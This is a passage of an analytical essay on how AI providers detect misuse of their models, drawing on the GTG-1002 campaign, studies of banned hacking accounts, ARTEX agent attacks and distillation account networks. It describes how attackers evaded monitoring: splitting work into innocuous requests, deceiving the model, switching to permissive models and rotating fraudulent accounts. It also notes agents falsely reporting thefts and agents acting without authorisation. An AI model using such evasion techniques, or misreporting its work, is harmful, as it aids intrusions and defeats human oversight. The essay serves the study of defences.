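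At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request for help finding vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule might well have flagged GTG-1002 on its first day, but it would also have flagged every developer checking their own code, making the group hard to pick out among the false alarms.

### Two ways to read the delay

This was arguably a success, because Anthropic uncovered a whole operation, which is the hardest thing for a monitor to catch. It could see activity against all 30 targets, while each victim could see only its own network. Some victims might not have noticed the intrusion until much later, or might never have connected it with the others. Anthropic warned them, cut off the group's access to Claude and passed technical clues to other AI companies. An analysis from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called detection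 within two weeks fast, given how hard the activity was to recognise.

No victim has said publicly whether it had already noticed the break-in. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but the targets' own defences or Claude's errors may have stopped them, so the failures do not show that the monitoring worked.

The less favourable reading is that the alarm came too late to prevent the intrusions that succeeded. The same SANS analysis points out that the group's AI could keep working against its targets throughout those two weeks. Anthropic's report includes two worked examples that show how much can happen in that time:

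| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a target, finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Together, these stages took Claude between three and ten hours and a person at most half an hour. A complete intrusion would take longer, because the group also had to collect passwords and move between machines. Even so, a monitor that takes days to raise an alarm can't reliably prevent an intrusion that takes hours.

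Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that Anthropic ultimately detected and disrupted the attack. He blamed the delay on the group's hidden network, its division of the work into harmless-looking parts, and its deception of the model. These methods made detection hard, and future attackers can use them too.

Banning the accounts could not undo the intrusions either. In one example, Claude had created a hidden user account on a victim's system to preserve access. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Removing the intruders was up to the victims, so notifying them was at least as important as banning the accounts. Anthropic has not said how quickly it notified each victim or whether the intruders were removed.

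The two readings are compatible because they concern different jobs. The monitoring worked well for investigation, since one alarm led to the whole known operation, but it failed to prevent intrusions at the handful of organisations that the group got into. The case cannot provide a detection rate because it doesn't show how many similar groups Anthropic missed.

### Doubts about the evidence

Outside experts were frustrated by how little they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the attacker's server addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. He added that the group's techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them.

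Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted much more detail. She asked how often people had to intervene, how reliable Claude's results were, and which tasks AI did faster than standard tools would have.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This answers the complaint that the findings were useless to defenders, at least for those who received the indicators. It doesn't help outside researchers verify Anthropic's account, and no recipient appears to have confirmed that account publicly.

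As evidence for the attribution to China, Graham cited the network the group used to hide its connections, a list of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and the operators' habit of keeping to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

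The working hours are the weakest evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate a schedule. The overlaps in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts raised this objection and that China's embassy in Washington declined to comment. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

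Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group that could use private models would choose an American company that was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Her theory is hard to reconcile with their efforts to hide, and Graham offered a simpler reason, which was that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent.

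If Saade is right, though, the case is weaker evidence for monitoring, because a group that wants attention is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Even if she is wrong about the motive, monitoring still misses groups that choose private models, since they never appear in a provider's records. The attackers a provider catches may therefore be less cautious than those it never sees.

The dispute over attribution has little bearing on the monitoring, because Anthropic's systems would have had to detect the same kind of intrusion if the operators had been criminals in another country.

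### Why a count of techniques would not have singled out the group

A simple way to look for serious attackers would be to count the hacking techniques each customer uses and investigate those who use the most. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) can be used to check whether this would have worked, because it compares GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking, using MITRE's ATT&CK framework. ATT&CK divides attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For instance, stealing passwords is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is a technique.

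GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. This is well above the median of 16, but dozens of attackers whom the researchers rated medium risk had similar profiles, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. GTG-1002 nevertheless received the maximum risk score of 100.

A threshold of 30 techniques would therefore have flagged the group along with many less dangerous attackers. A higher threshold would have missed the group while still flagging some low-risk attackers. In practice the count would have worked even less well, because the figure of 30 covers the group's whole operation as investigators understood it afterwards. The total would have been lower early in the campaign, and each of the group's many accounts may have shown only part of it. The comparison also includes only known attackers. A count across all customers would have flagged penetration testers too, because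 they use many of the same techniques.

Guru and colleagues argue that the difference lay in how the group connected the techniques. The group's software let Claude carry out one step, interpret the result and choose the next, with little human direction. The ATT&CK framework has no category for this. Someone who asks for help with 30 unrelated scripts may use as many techniques as someone who has Claude run a break-in from start to finish.

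The risk score takes into account who the attacker is and how much harm the attack did or could do. Anthropic knew much of that about GTG-1002 only after investigating. Detection needs signs that are visible while an attack is under way, so the score isn't a ready-made alternative.

### Changes to Anthropic's detection

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic added ways to detect similar behaviour, and it later improved its cyber classifiers. In November it said it was still prototyping early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and developing methods for investigating operations spread across many accounts. Both projects address weaknesses that the case exposed.

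According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 Anthropic was extending its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most common among high-risk attackers. It was also developing signals for behaviour that the ATT&CK framework leaves out, such as long sequences of steps without human input and decisions by the model about where to go next in a network.

The company had meanwhile introduced real-time blocking on its most capable models for prohibited activity such as ransomware development or large-scale data exfiltration. If this had been in place in September 2025, it might have interrupted GTG-1002 during the thefts, when the purpose of the work was easiest to recognise. It would probably have been less effective against the earlier scanning and testing, which look the same in a legitimate security test. Trajectory Labs later tested Fable 5.1 and found that some work could still get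 through when it was divided into permitted requests.

Anthropic has not published a test of how soon its new systems would detect a replay of the GTG-1002 campaign. Such a test would be the most direct measure of whether detection time has fallen from two weeks to days or hours, but it would provide little evidence about attackers who change their methods.

The new signals may also become less distinctive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker its investigators have studied, from state agencies to individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the group's framework did. A monitor that recognises this pattern could therefore catch many attackers besides GTG-1002. But legitimate security testers can download the same software, so the monitor will still have to distinguish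 users who have permission to attack their targets from those who don't.

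## What providers' reports on banned attackers show

Besides individual hacking operations such as GTG-1002, AI companies publish reports on larger numbers of attackers they have banned. These reports are useful for learning how hackers use AI models, but they are poor evidence of how well monitoring works because they leave out every attacker it missed.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations. It banned more hackers than this during the year, but the researchers kept only the accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. They processed each account in four steps:

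1. They produced a summary of what the user had done.
2. They extracted the attack techniques described in the summary.
3. They matched each technique to an entry in ATT&CK, the standard catalogue.
4. They gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The second figure may be low partly because this work is harder to recognise than malware development, which is often obvious from the request. Commands that connect one machine to another look like ordinary system administration.

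The risk score adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the harm the attack did or could do. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware would still get a substantial score even if no victim was known. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

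### Which accounts were the most dangerous

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. The attackers who used only the chat interface or the API were just as dangerous on average, so the choice of product doesn't help a monitor decide whom to investigate. The 80% figure may overstate how much hackers in general prefer the coding agent, because the researchers left out accounts they couldn't classify, and an agent's trace makes activity easier to classify.

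Technical skill and the number of techniques were both weak predictors of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the full score. Each accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation in risk.

Movement between machines was the best single marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. A provider with limited time for investigations would therefore do better to look for work inside a victim's network than for signs of expertise. However, the sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding, the sample is missing many of the accounts that would show a link between skill and danger.

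### Why better detection could raise the measured risk

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of the year, so the actual mix stays the same, but the provider gets better at detecting the higher-risk ones.

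| Invented example | Low-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 33% |
| Second half | 200 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 56% |

In general, the ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts in a sample of banned users is

(H / L) × (r_H / r_L)

where *H* and *L* are the real numbers of higher-risk and low-risk attackers, and *r_H* and *r_L* are the detection rates for each. For better detection to explain the whole rise in Anthropic's figures, *r_H / r_L* would have to have grown about 2.5 times.

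The timing makes part of this large change plausible. The two halves of the study meet in September 2025, when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 and began adding ways to detect similar behaviour. The scores could also have risen without any change in who was caught. Two of their components depend on what investigators learn about the attacker and the victims, so a more thorough investigation can raise an account's rating from low to medium risk.

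Guru and colleagues report that attackers' requests to list the accounts on a network became 8.9% more common and requests to automate data theft 6.2% more common, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12%. This fits their view that attackers were using AI more often during live intrusions, but the same pattern would appear if the monitor had become better at detecting such intrusions.

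Some of the increase is probably real, since models became much better at long tasks during the year and the study describes low-skilled users doing work that only a few high-risk attackers had done before. The size of the real increase is unknown, but Anthropic could estimate it better by running its newer detectors on any sessions it still holds from early 2025. If they found many high-risk attackers whom the older detectors had missed, the real increase would be smaller than the published one.

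The same problem will affect any repeat of the study. Because Anthropic has been adapting its classifiers to high-risk attackers, the next sample is likely to contain more of them even if the actual number of such attackers stays the same.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes fewer attackers in much more detail. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five main hacking cases:

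- GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation whose methods match public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard.
- GTG-50014 is a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it.
- GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates.
- GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from attacking hotel booking companies to attacking AI companies.
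- GTG-50029 is a French-speaking political activist who worked alone.

The table gives what Anthropic has published about the questions that matter most for monitoring.

| Case | Length of activity | Harm before disruption | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Total not given | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight; over 300,000 national identity records stolen | Not given |
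| GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters) | Total not given; one stolen key in use for about three weeks | More than a terabyte taken from one company; data of about 200 organisations taken through another | Not given |
| GTG-10007 | Total not given; at least a month of research into software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen | Not given |
| GTG-50020 | Total not given; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days | About 26 gigabytes taken from one victim; an AI vendor's access keys stolen | Not given |
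| GTG-50029 | About a month | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases taken | Not given |

None of the entries gives both the date of the first malicious request and the date of the first alarm, so readers can't calculate how long Anthropic took to detect an operation. The partial figures suggest that it sometimes took weeks. The activist continued for a month, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Both used stolen keys, so their requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

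The intrusions themselves took far less time. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. As with GTG-1002, a monitor that took even one day to detect the misuse would have been too late to prevent the intrusion.

Some of the work should also have been fairly easy to recognise. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic prohibits using its models to evade antivirus software, and defenders have much less reason to do this than to scan a network. Yet the group had stolen data from several organisations before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic doesn't report whether its systems blocked any of these requests.

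The table doesn't show how often monitoring acts too late, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. If a classifier stopped an attacker on the first day, there would be no victims and little to report. The selection therefore favours operations that monitoring was slow to catch, although it also leaves out any that monitoring never caught.

The lack of information about what first alerted Anthropic is a more serious gap. If Anthropic's own monitor raised the alarm, the case is evidence that monitoring works, even if it was slow, but if a victim or another company alerted Anthropic, the monitor had missed the attacker until then. In the same report, Anthropic states that it first identified one Russian propaganda operation, in the Central African Republic, after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. An outside lead is at least possible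 for GTG-20006 too, because in July 2026 Microsoft had published an account of the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi.

### Why Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos

All these operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and that the safeguards on those two models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The lack of detected activity is some evidence that the safeguards work, but it has several other possible explanations.

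Fable 5 came out in June but was unavailable for most of that month, so general users had access to it for little more than two months by the end of August. Mythos was open only to vetted users. An operation that began on Fable in July might still have been under investigation, or undiscovered, when the report's coverage ended.

Attackers may have stayed away because of Fable's reputation for blocking security work or because they would have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. That would be a success for the safeguards, but it wouldn't show how many determined attackers they would stop. Not everyone who wanted a stronger model was deterred. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed.

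Blocking may also have hidden some attempts to misuse Fable. When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An attacker who started on Fable could therefore have done all the successful work with Opus, and an investigator might reasonably have recorded the case as misuse of Opus.

The remaining possibility is that attackers used Fable and Anthropic didn't notice. Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 suggest how this could happen, since the testers got useful work out of the model by asking only for steps that the rules permit.

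Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether the finding covers every cyber investigation it carried out or only the published cases. If it covers only the five cases, it is weak evidence. Suppose that one in ten hacking operations had used Fable at some point. The chance that none of five independent cases would involve it is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Absence from a hundred investigations would be much more informative. Anthropic could also help distinguish between the explanations by publishing how many of Fable's blocked requests its investigators judged to be real attacks. A large number would suggest that blocking explains the absence, while a very small number would suggest deterrence or undetected use.

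### Reports from Google and OpenAI

Google published two threat reports in the autumn of 2026 that, unlike Anthropic's, also cover attackers' use of other companies' AI tools. Google's threat researchers can compare records of Gemini use with malware and other evidence from real break-ins, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about AI-assisted hacking. This is a considerable advantage because evidence from a break-in doesn't depend on whether a provider's monitor raised an alarm.

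Google Threat Intelligence Group's September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from prompting to autonomy. Its November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving to systems in which several AI agents work together without close direction. Anthropic describes the same trend. Because both companies report it, the change is more likely to be real and not just a result of Anthropic's better detection.

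OpenAI publishes totals as well as individual cases. Vehent (2026) notes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks by October 2025. These networks include propaganda and fraud operations as well as hackers.

The three companies' figures can't be added together or compared. Anthropic's study counts accounts, while OpenAI's total counts networks, each of which may include many accounts. Google follows attackers across several companies' tools. The same group could appear in all three companies' reports.

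### The unknown total

None of these reports can be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attackers the providers missed. If 832 were the complete count of hackers that Anthropic caught in a year, that could be 90% of about 920 hackers or 10% of about 8,300.

Changes in the number of bans over time are just as ambiguous. If a provider bans twice as many hackers as last year, it may have improved its monitoring, or twice as many hackers may be using its models. If the number of bans falls, attackers may have given up, moved to another model or learned to avoid detection.

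A provider could get a rough estimate by comparing its own list of attackers with a list that someone else compiled independently. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a provider bans 100 hacking operations in a year. Incident responders, who investigate break-ins from the victims' side, separately identify 40 operations that used the provider's model, and 10 of these are among the 100. The provider had therefore caught 10 of the responders' 40, which suggests a detection rate of 25%. With *n₁* and *n₂* for the lengths of the two lists and *m* for the overlap, the estimated total is

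N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (100 × 40) / 10 = 400

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. But careless attackers are easier for everyone to find. This makes the overlap too large, so the method tends to overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the total. The provider also has to leave out any operation it found because of a tip from the responders.

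### Where an independent list could come from

Victims' computers, the most obvious source for an independent list of AI-enabled attacks, rarely contain proof that an attacker used AI, let alone proof of which model. Malware sometimes contains instructions to contact a particular model, and very fast activity suggests an automated attacker, but *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that attackers could learn to fake or hide such signs. It also cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, so an independent list would miss most cases.

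Attackers' own servers provide much better evidence, because they may hold complete records of the attackers' sessions with a model. Security researchers sometimes find these servers open to the internet, and police can seize them. A provider that received the records could find the same sessions in its own logs and check whether its monitor had flagged them, and at which step. The main weakness of this evidence is that attackers who leave their servers open are probably careless in other ways, and so easier to catch.

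Providers could also exchange lists of banned attackers. If an attacker banned by one company also used a second company's model, the second company could check whether it had noticed the misuse. The essay proposes a public-interest exchange in which AI companies, cloud companies and others would pool such signals. Providers have a commercial reason to hesitate, since the results would expose their failures, but an exchange could publish combined figures.

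A provider could measure part of the problem by hiring testers to open ordinary accounts and carry out simulated attacks on computers set up for the purpose, without telling the people who run the monitoring. The provider would then know the total number of attacks, including any the monitoring missed. If the monitoring caught 40 of 50, the detection rate for attacks of that kind would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The exercise would also measure the time from the first malicious request to the ban, which none of the September cases shows. It couldn't measure how well the monitoring detects methods the testers didn't think of.

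The essay also recommends honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots can show how many attacks come from AI agents, including those that no provider can monitor, but they don't measure a provider's detection rate.

### The attacks of October 2026

Interest in those unmonitored models grew during the wave of incidents in October 2026. In *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, Lake (2026) lists among its causes attacks by human hackers, AI agents that took unauthorised actions, and old software flaws that researchers found with AI's help. Only the attacks by human hackers are relevant to monitoring for misuse.

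Many of those attacks used ARTEX, a free program that directs a team of AI agents through an intrusion. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so each user connects it to one, such as the American model Claude or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Between late September and early October, an attacker broke into South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In a separate case, attackers using ARTEX broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which gave them access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Vapor Panda, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, ran a third campaign. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group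 Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that this campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, with extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries.

The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies remained available. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, 1,608 of them live at the time. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported that researchers had found 8,427 exposed control panels by December, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. These aren't counts of attackers, because some panels presumably belong to honest testers, and the researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved could appear more than once.

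### Which models the attackers used

Of the systems Check Point found, ten had exposed their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and choice of models. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Chinese models dominated, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and that American models were set up on three of the ten. Check Point saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

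Anthropic's safeguards disrupted the attacker's work in this incident, which would look like a success to Anthropic, but the attacker lost the use of only one model. Anthropic's records would contain the refusals or blocks and then no further activity, which would be hard to distinguish from the records of an attacker who had given up.

The attacker in the South Korean case used similar models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike found the attacker's files in open directories and identified DeepSeek v4.1-flash as the main model. The attacker also used Claude Code, which led to headlines about Claude. However, Claude Code can run with other companies' models, and at least some of the attacker's sessions used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 or the American model Grok 4.6. Anthropic's monitors would not have received those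 requests. CrowdStrike's published findings don't show which model the other sessions used.

Vehent argues that these campaigns show the limits of banning accounts. Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek and GLM, and an attacker who does so has no account to ban. Vehent adds that the attackers didn't need a frontier model, because they relied on familiar weaknesses, such as services that return another customer's records when someone changes a number in the request.

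The argument holds for attackers who run their own models, but the October evidence doesn't show that most attackers did. CrowdStrike thinks the South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, every request passed through at least one company that could have monitored it. The FBI notes that DeepSeek's Flash models showed no observable safeguards when users described their work as penetration testing. So the problem may have been that nobody with access to the traffic acted on it.

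Other sources offer better evidence of self-hosting. Vehent cites Google's September finding that a China-linked group ran open-weight models on cloud computers it had broken into, so that its victims paid for the computing power. The South Korean security company Genians has found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky has used and experimented with models on its own machines. Neither finding indicates how common self-hosting is.

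Criminals have little financial reason to buy their own hardware. Antipov (2026), in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, reports that agents in one October campaign processed 36 billion tokens at a cost of about $700 to $1,500. That is two to four cents per million tokens. At such prices, the main reason to run a model privately is to avoid monitoring, and attackers don't need to do so if their provider isn't monitoring them.

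### How much hacking escapes monitoring altogether

The ten exposed databases are the closest thing to a sample of which models attackers choose, but they support only a very rough estimate. Three of the ten had an American model set up. With so few databases, the true share among ARTEX users could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, even if the sample were random. It isn't random, because the databases belong to operators who misconfigured their servers. ARTEX also comes from China, so its users may be more likely than other hackers to choose Chinese models. Anthropic's 832 accounts have the opposite bias, because all of them used Claude.

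The share of AI-assisted attacks that use a monitored model, *s*, limits how many even an excellent monitor can catch. If monitoring detects a fraction *r* of those attacks, it catches *s* × *r* of all AI-assisted attacks. With *s* at 30% and *r* at 90%, that is 27%. Stricter monitoring can raise *r* but also lower *s*, as the operator who abandoned Opus 5.5 shows.

Moving an attacker to a weaker model still has some value. In one campaign Check Point examined, agents pursued 292 objectives and sent more than 400,000 messages trying to steal cryptocurrency. They stole none, and sometimes reported a theft that hadn't happened. In another, agents stole over 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, but only three were usable. A stronger model might have done better. But weaker models are evidently good enough for some serious attacks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow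 Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda got into foreign ministries with DeepSeek and another commercial model, which is not named in the summary.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave monitored services if open models become similarly cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The October campaigns fit the last two conditions. If the prediction is right, providers' reports will cover a shrinking and less representative share of AI-assisted hacking, and the attackers they describe will increasingly be those who need a frontier model or don't expect to be caught.

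## Networks of fraudulent and stolen accounts

A ban stops an attacker only if the attacker can't easily get another account. In account rotation, someone keeps using a model through new, shared or stolen accounts after the provider has banned their earlier ones or become likely to. To prevent this, the provider has to link accounts by working out which ones serve the same person or organisation.

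The best evidence about linking accounts comes from a different kind of misuse, illicit distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic calls the practice illicit when a rival covertly collects Claude's answers on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want its answers need accounts under false names or someone else's. They need many accounts to collect enough answers, and Anthropic has published more figures about these networks than about any hacking group's accounts.

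### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Anthropic attributes the largest known distillation campaign against Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account.

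Dividing the 151 million by 3,500 gives roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, but the true average was probably much lower because the campaign used many more accounts over time. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic gave an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 1,150 per account (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

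The two counts suggest that most of the campaign took place after Anthropic identified it. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, and average traffic would have risen from about 640,000 exchanges a day to more than 2 million. Some of this increase may not be real, because investigators may later have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

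Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When it banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

### How long the campaigns lasted

Anthropic first disclosed campaigns of this kind in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names three Chinese companies and attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to them in total. The September report covers seven companies, and the table includes those for which Anthropic has published exchange counts.

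| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | No period |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
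| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The last column gives the periods over which Anthropic counted exchanges. These don't show when a campaign began or ended, and the February disclosure gives no dates. We therefore can't tell how long each campaign ran before Anthropic stopped it, but there are some lower limits. Alibaba's ran from 22 April into July, so it lasted at least ten weeks. Anthropic detected MiniMax's while it was still active. Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, and MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the model within 24 hours.

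Moonshot and DeepSeek are the most discouraging cases. Anthropic exposed both in February and found much larger campaigns by both in the summer, so they either came back with new accounts or never left. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dates the activity to at least late 2024. By then, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

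Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

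The ministry's second argument is about whether distillation is wrong, and would not excuse opening accounts under false identities. But nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Its claim that certain accounts belonged to the same network is easier to accept than its claim about who was behind them, because it could have identified a network correctly and still named the wrong company.

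### The signals that link accounts

Providers look for several kinds of connection between accounts:

- Payment: accounts share a card or another means of payment.
- Network: requests come from the same internet addresses or servers.
- Timing: accounts become active together or divide a steady flow of work between them.
- Content: accounts send similar prompts or work on the same unusual task.

Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, apparently because software was spreading the work evenly over them. Details attached to the requests led Anthropic to individual researchers at the company. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account, but the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

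The content of requests can reveal misuse even when each request is harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar, but the prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

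One shared signal is rarely enough to link two accounts, because a large provider has so many pairs to compare. With *N* accounts there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal, the provider would find about 500,000 false links. If it required a match on two such signals, and chance matches on them were independent, it would expect less than one false link.

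The signals that link accounts are often not independent. Two employees of one company may share a payment card, a network and working hours, and students in a university class may send nearly identical prompts on the same afternoon. A provider that treated each match as separate evidence would be far too confident that these people were a fraud ring.

### Why resellers and shared services weaken the signals

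Companies that distil Claude often reach it through resellers, known in the trade as "transfer stations". A reseller sends its customers' requests through a large number of accounts that it runs. Anthropic found one such network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts open at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

A reseller makes the signals misleading in two ways. Payment and network data may correctly link the reseller's accounts, but they identify the reseller, not the customer behind a particular request. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One customer's requests may also be spread over hundreds of accounts that other people use too, so an investigator who finds a hacking session on a reseller's account can't assume that the account's other sessions belong to the hacker.

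Legitimate intermediaries cause a milder form of the same problem. Many customers reach models through cloud companies or services that offer several companies' models, so a model's developer may know little about who is using it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory warns that some of these services automatically obscure details about their users. It also describes teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions, and companies splitting their work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

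In Moonshot's campaign, neither the volume nor the content of a single account's requests would have attracted much attention. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, compared with about 850 for Alibaba's accounts at their peak. The requests were also varied, since real customers had written them for their own purposes.

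DeepSeek did something similar with certain users of coding agents. So a hacker who chose DeepSeek to avoid American monitoring could in principle have been using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic's monitor might have detected the hacking, but a ban would have closed only one of DeepSeek's fraudulent accounts, and the hacker could have carried on without noticing.

Resellers give the provider another way to catch hackers, because accounts opened with false details are suspicious whatever the customer does with them. Anthropic found that a fraudulent dating-app business depended mostly on accounts from Chinese reseller networks, and says that its general systems against account abuse often close such accounts. A provider can therefore remove some hackers without detecting their hacking. Anthropic also tries to trace networks to the organisation responsible instead of banning their accounts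 one at a time, and can require holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

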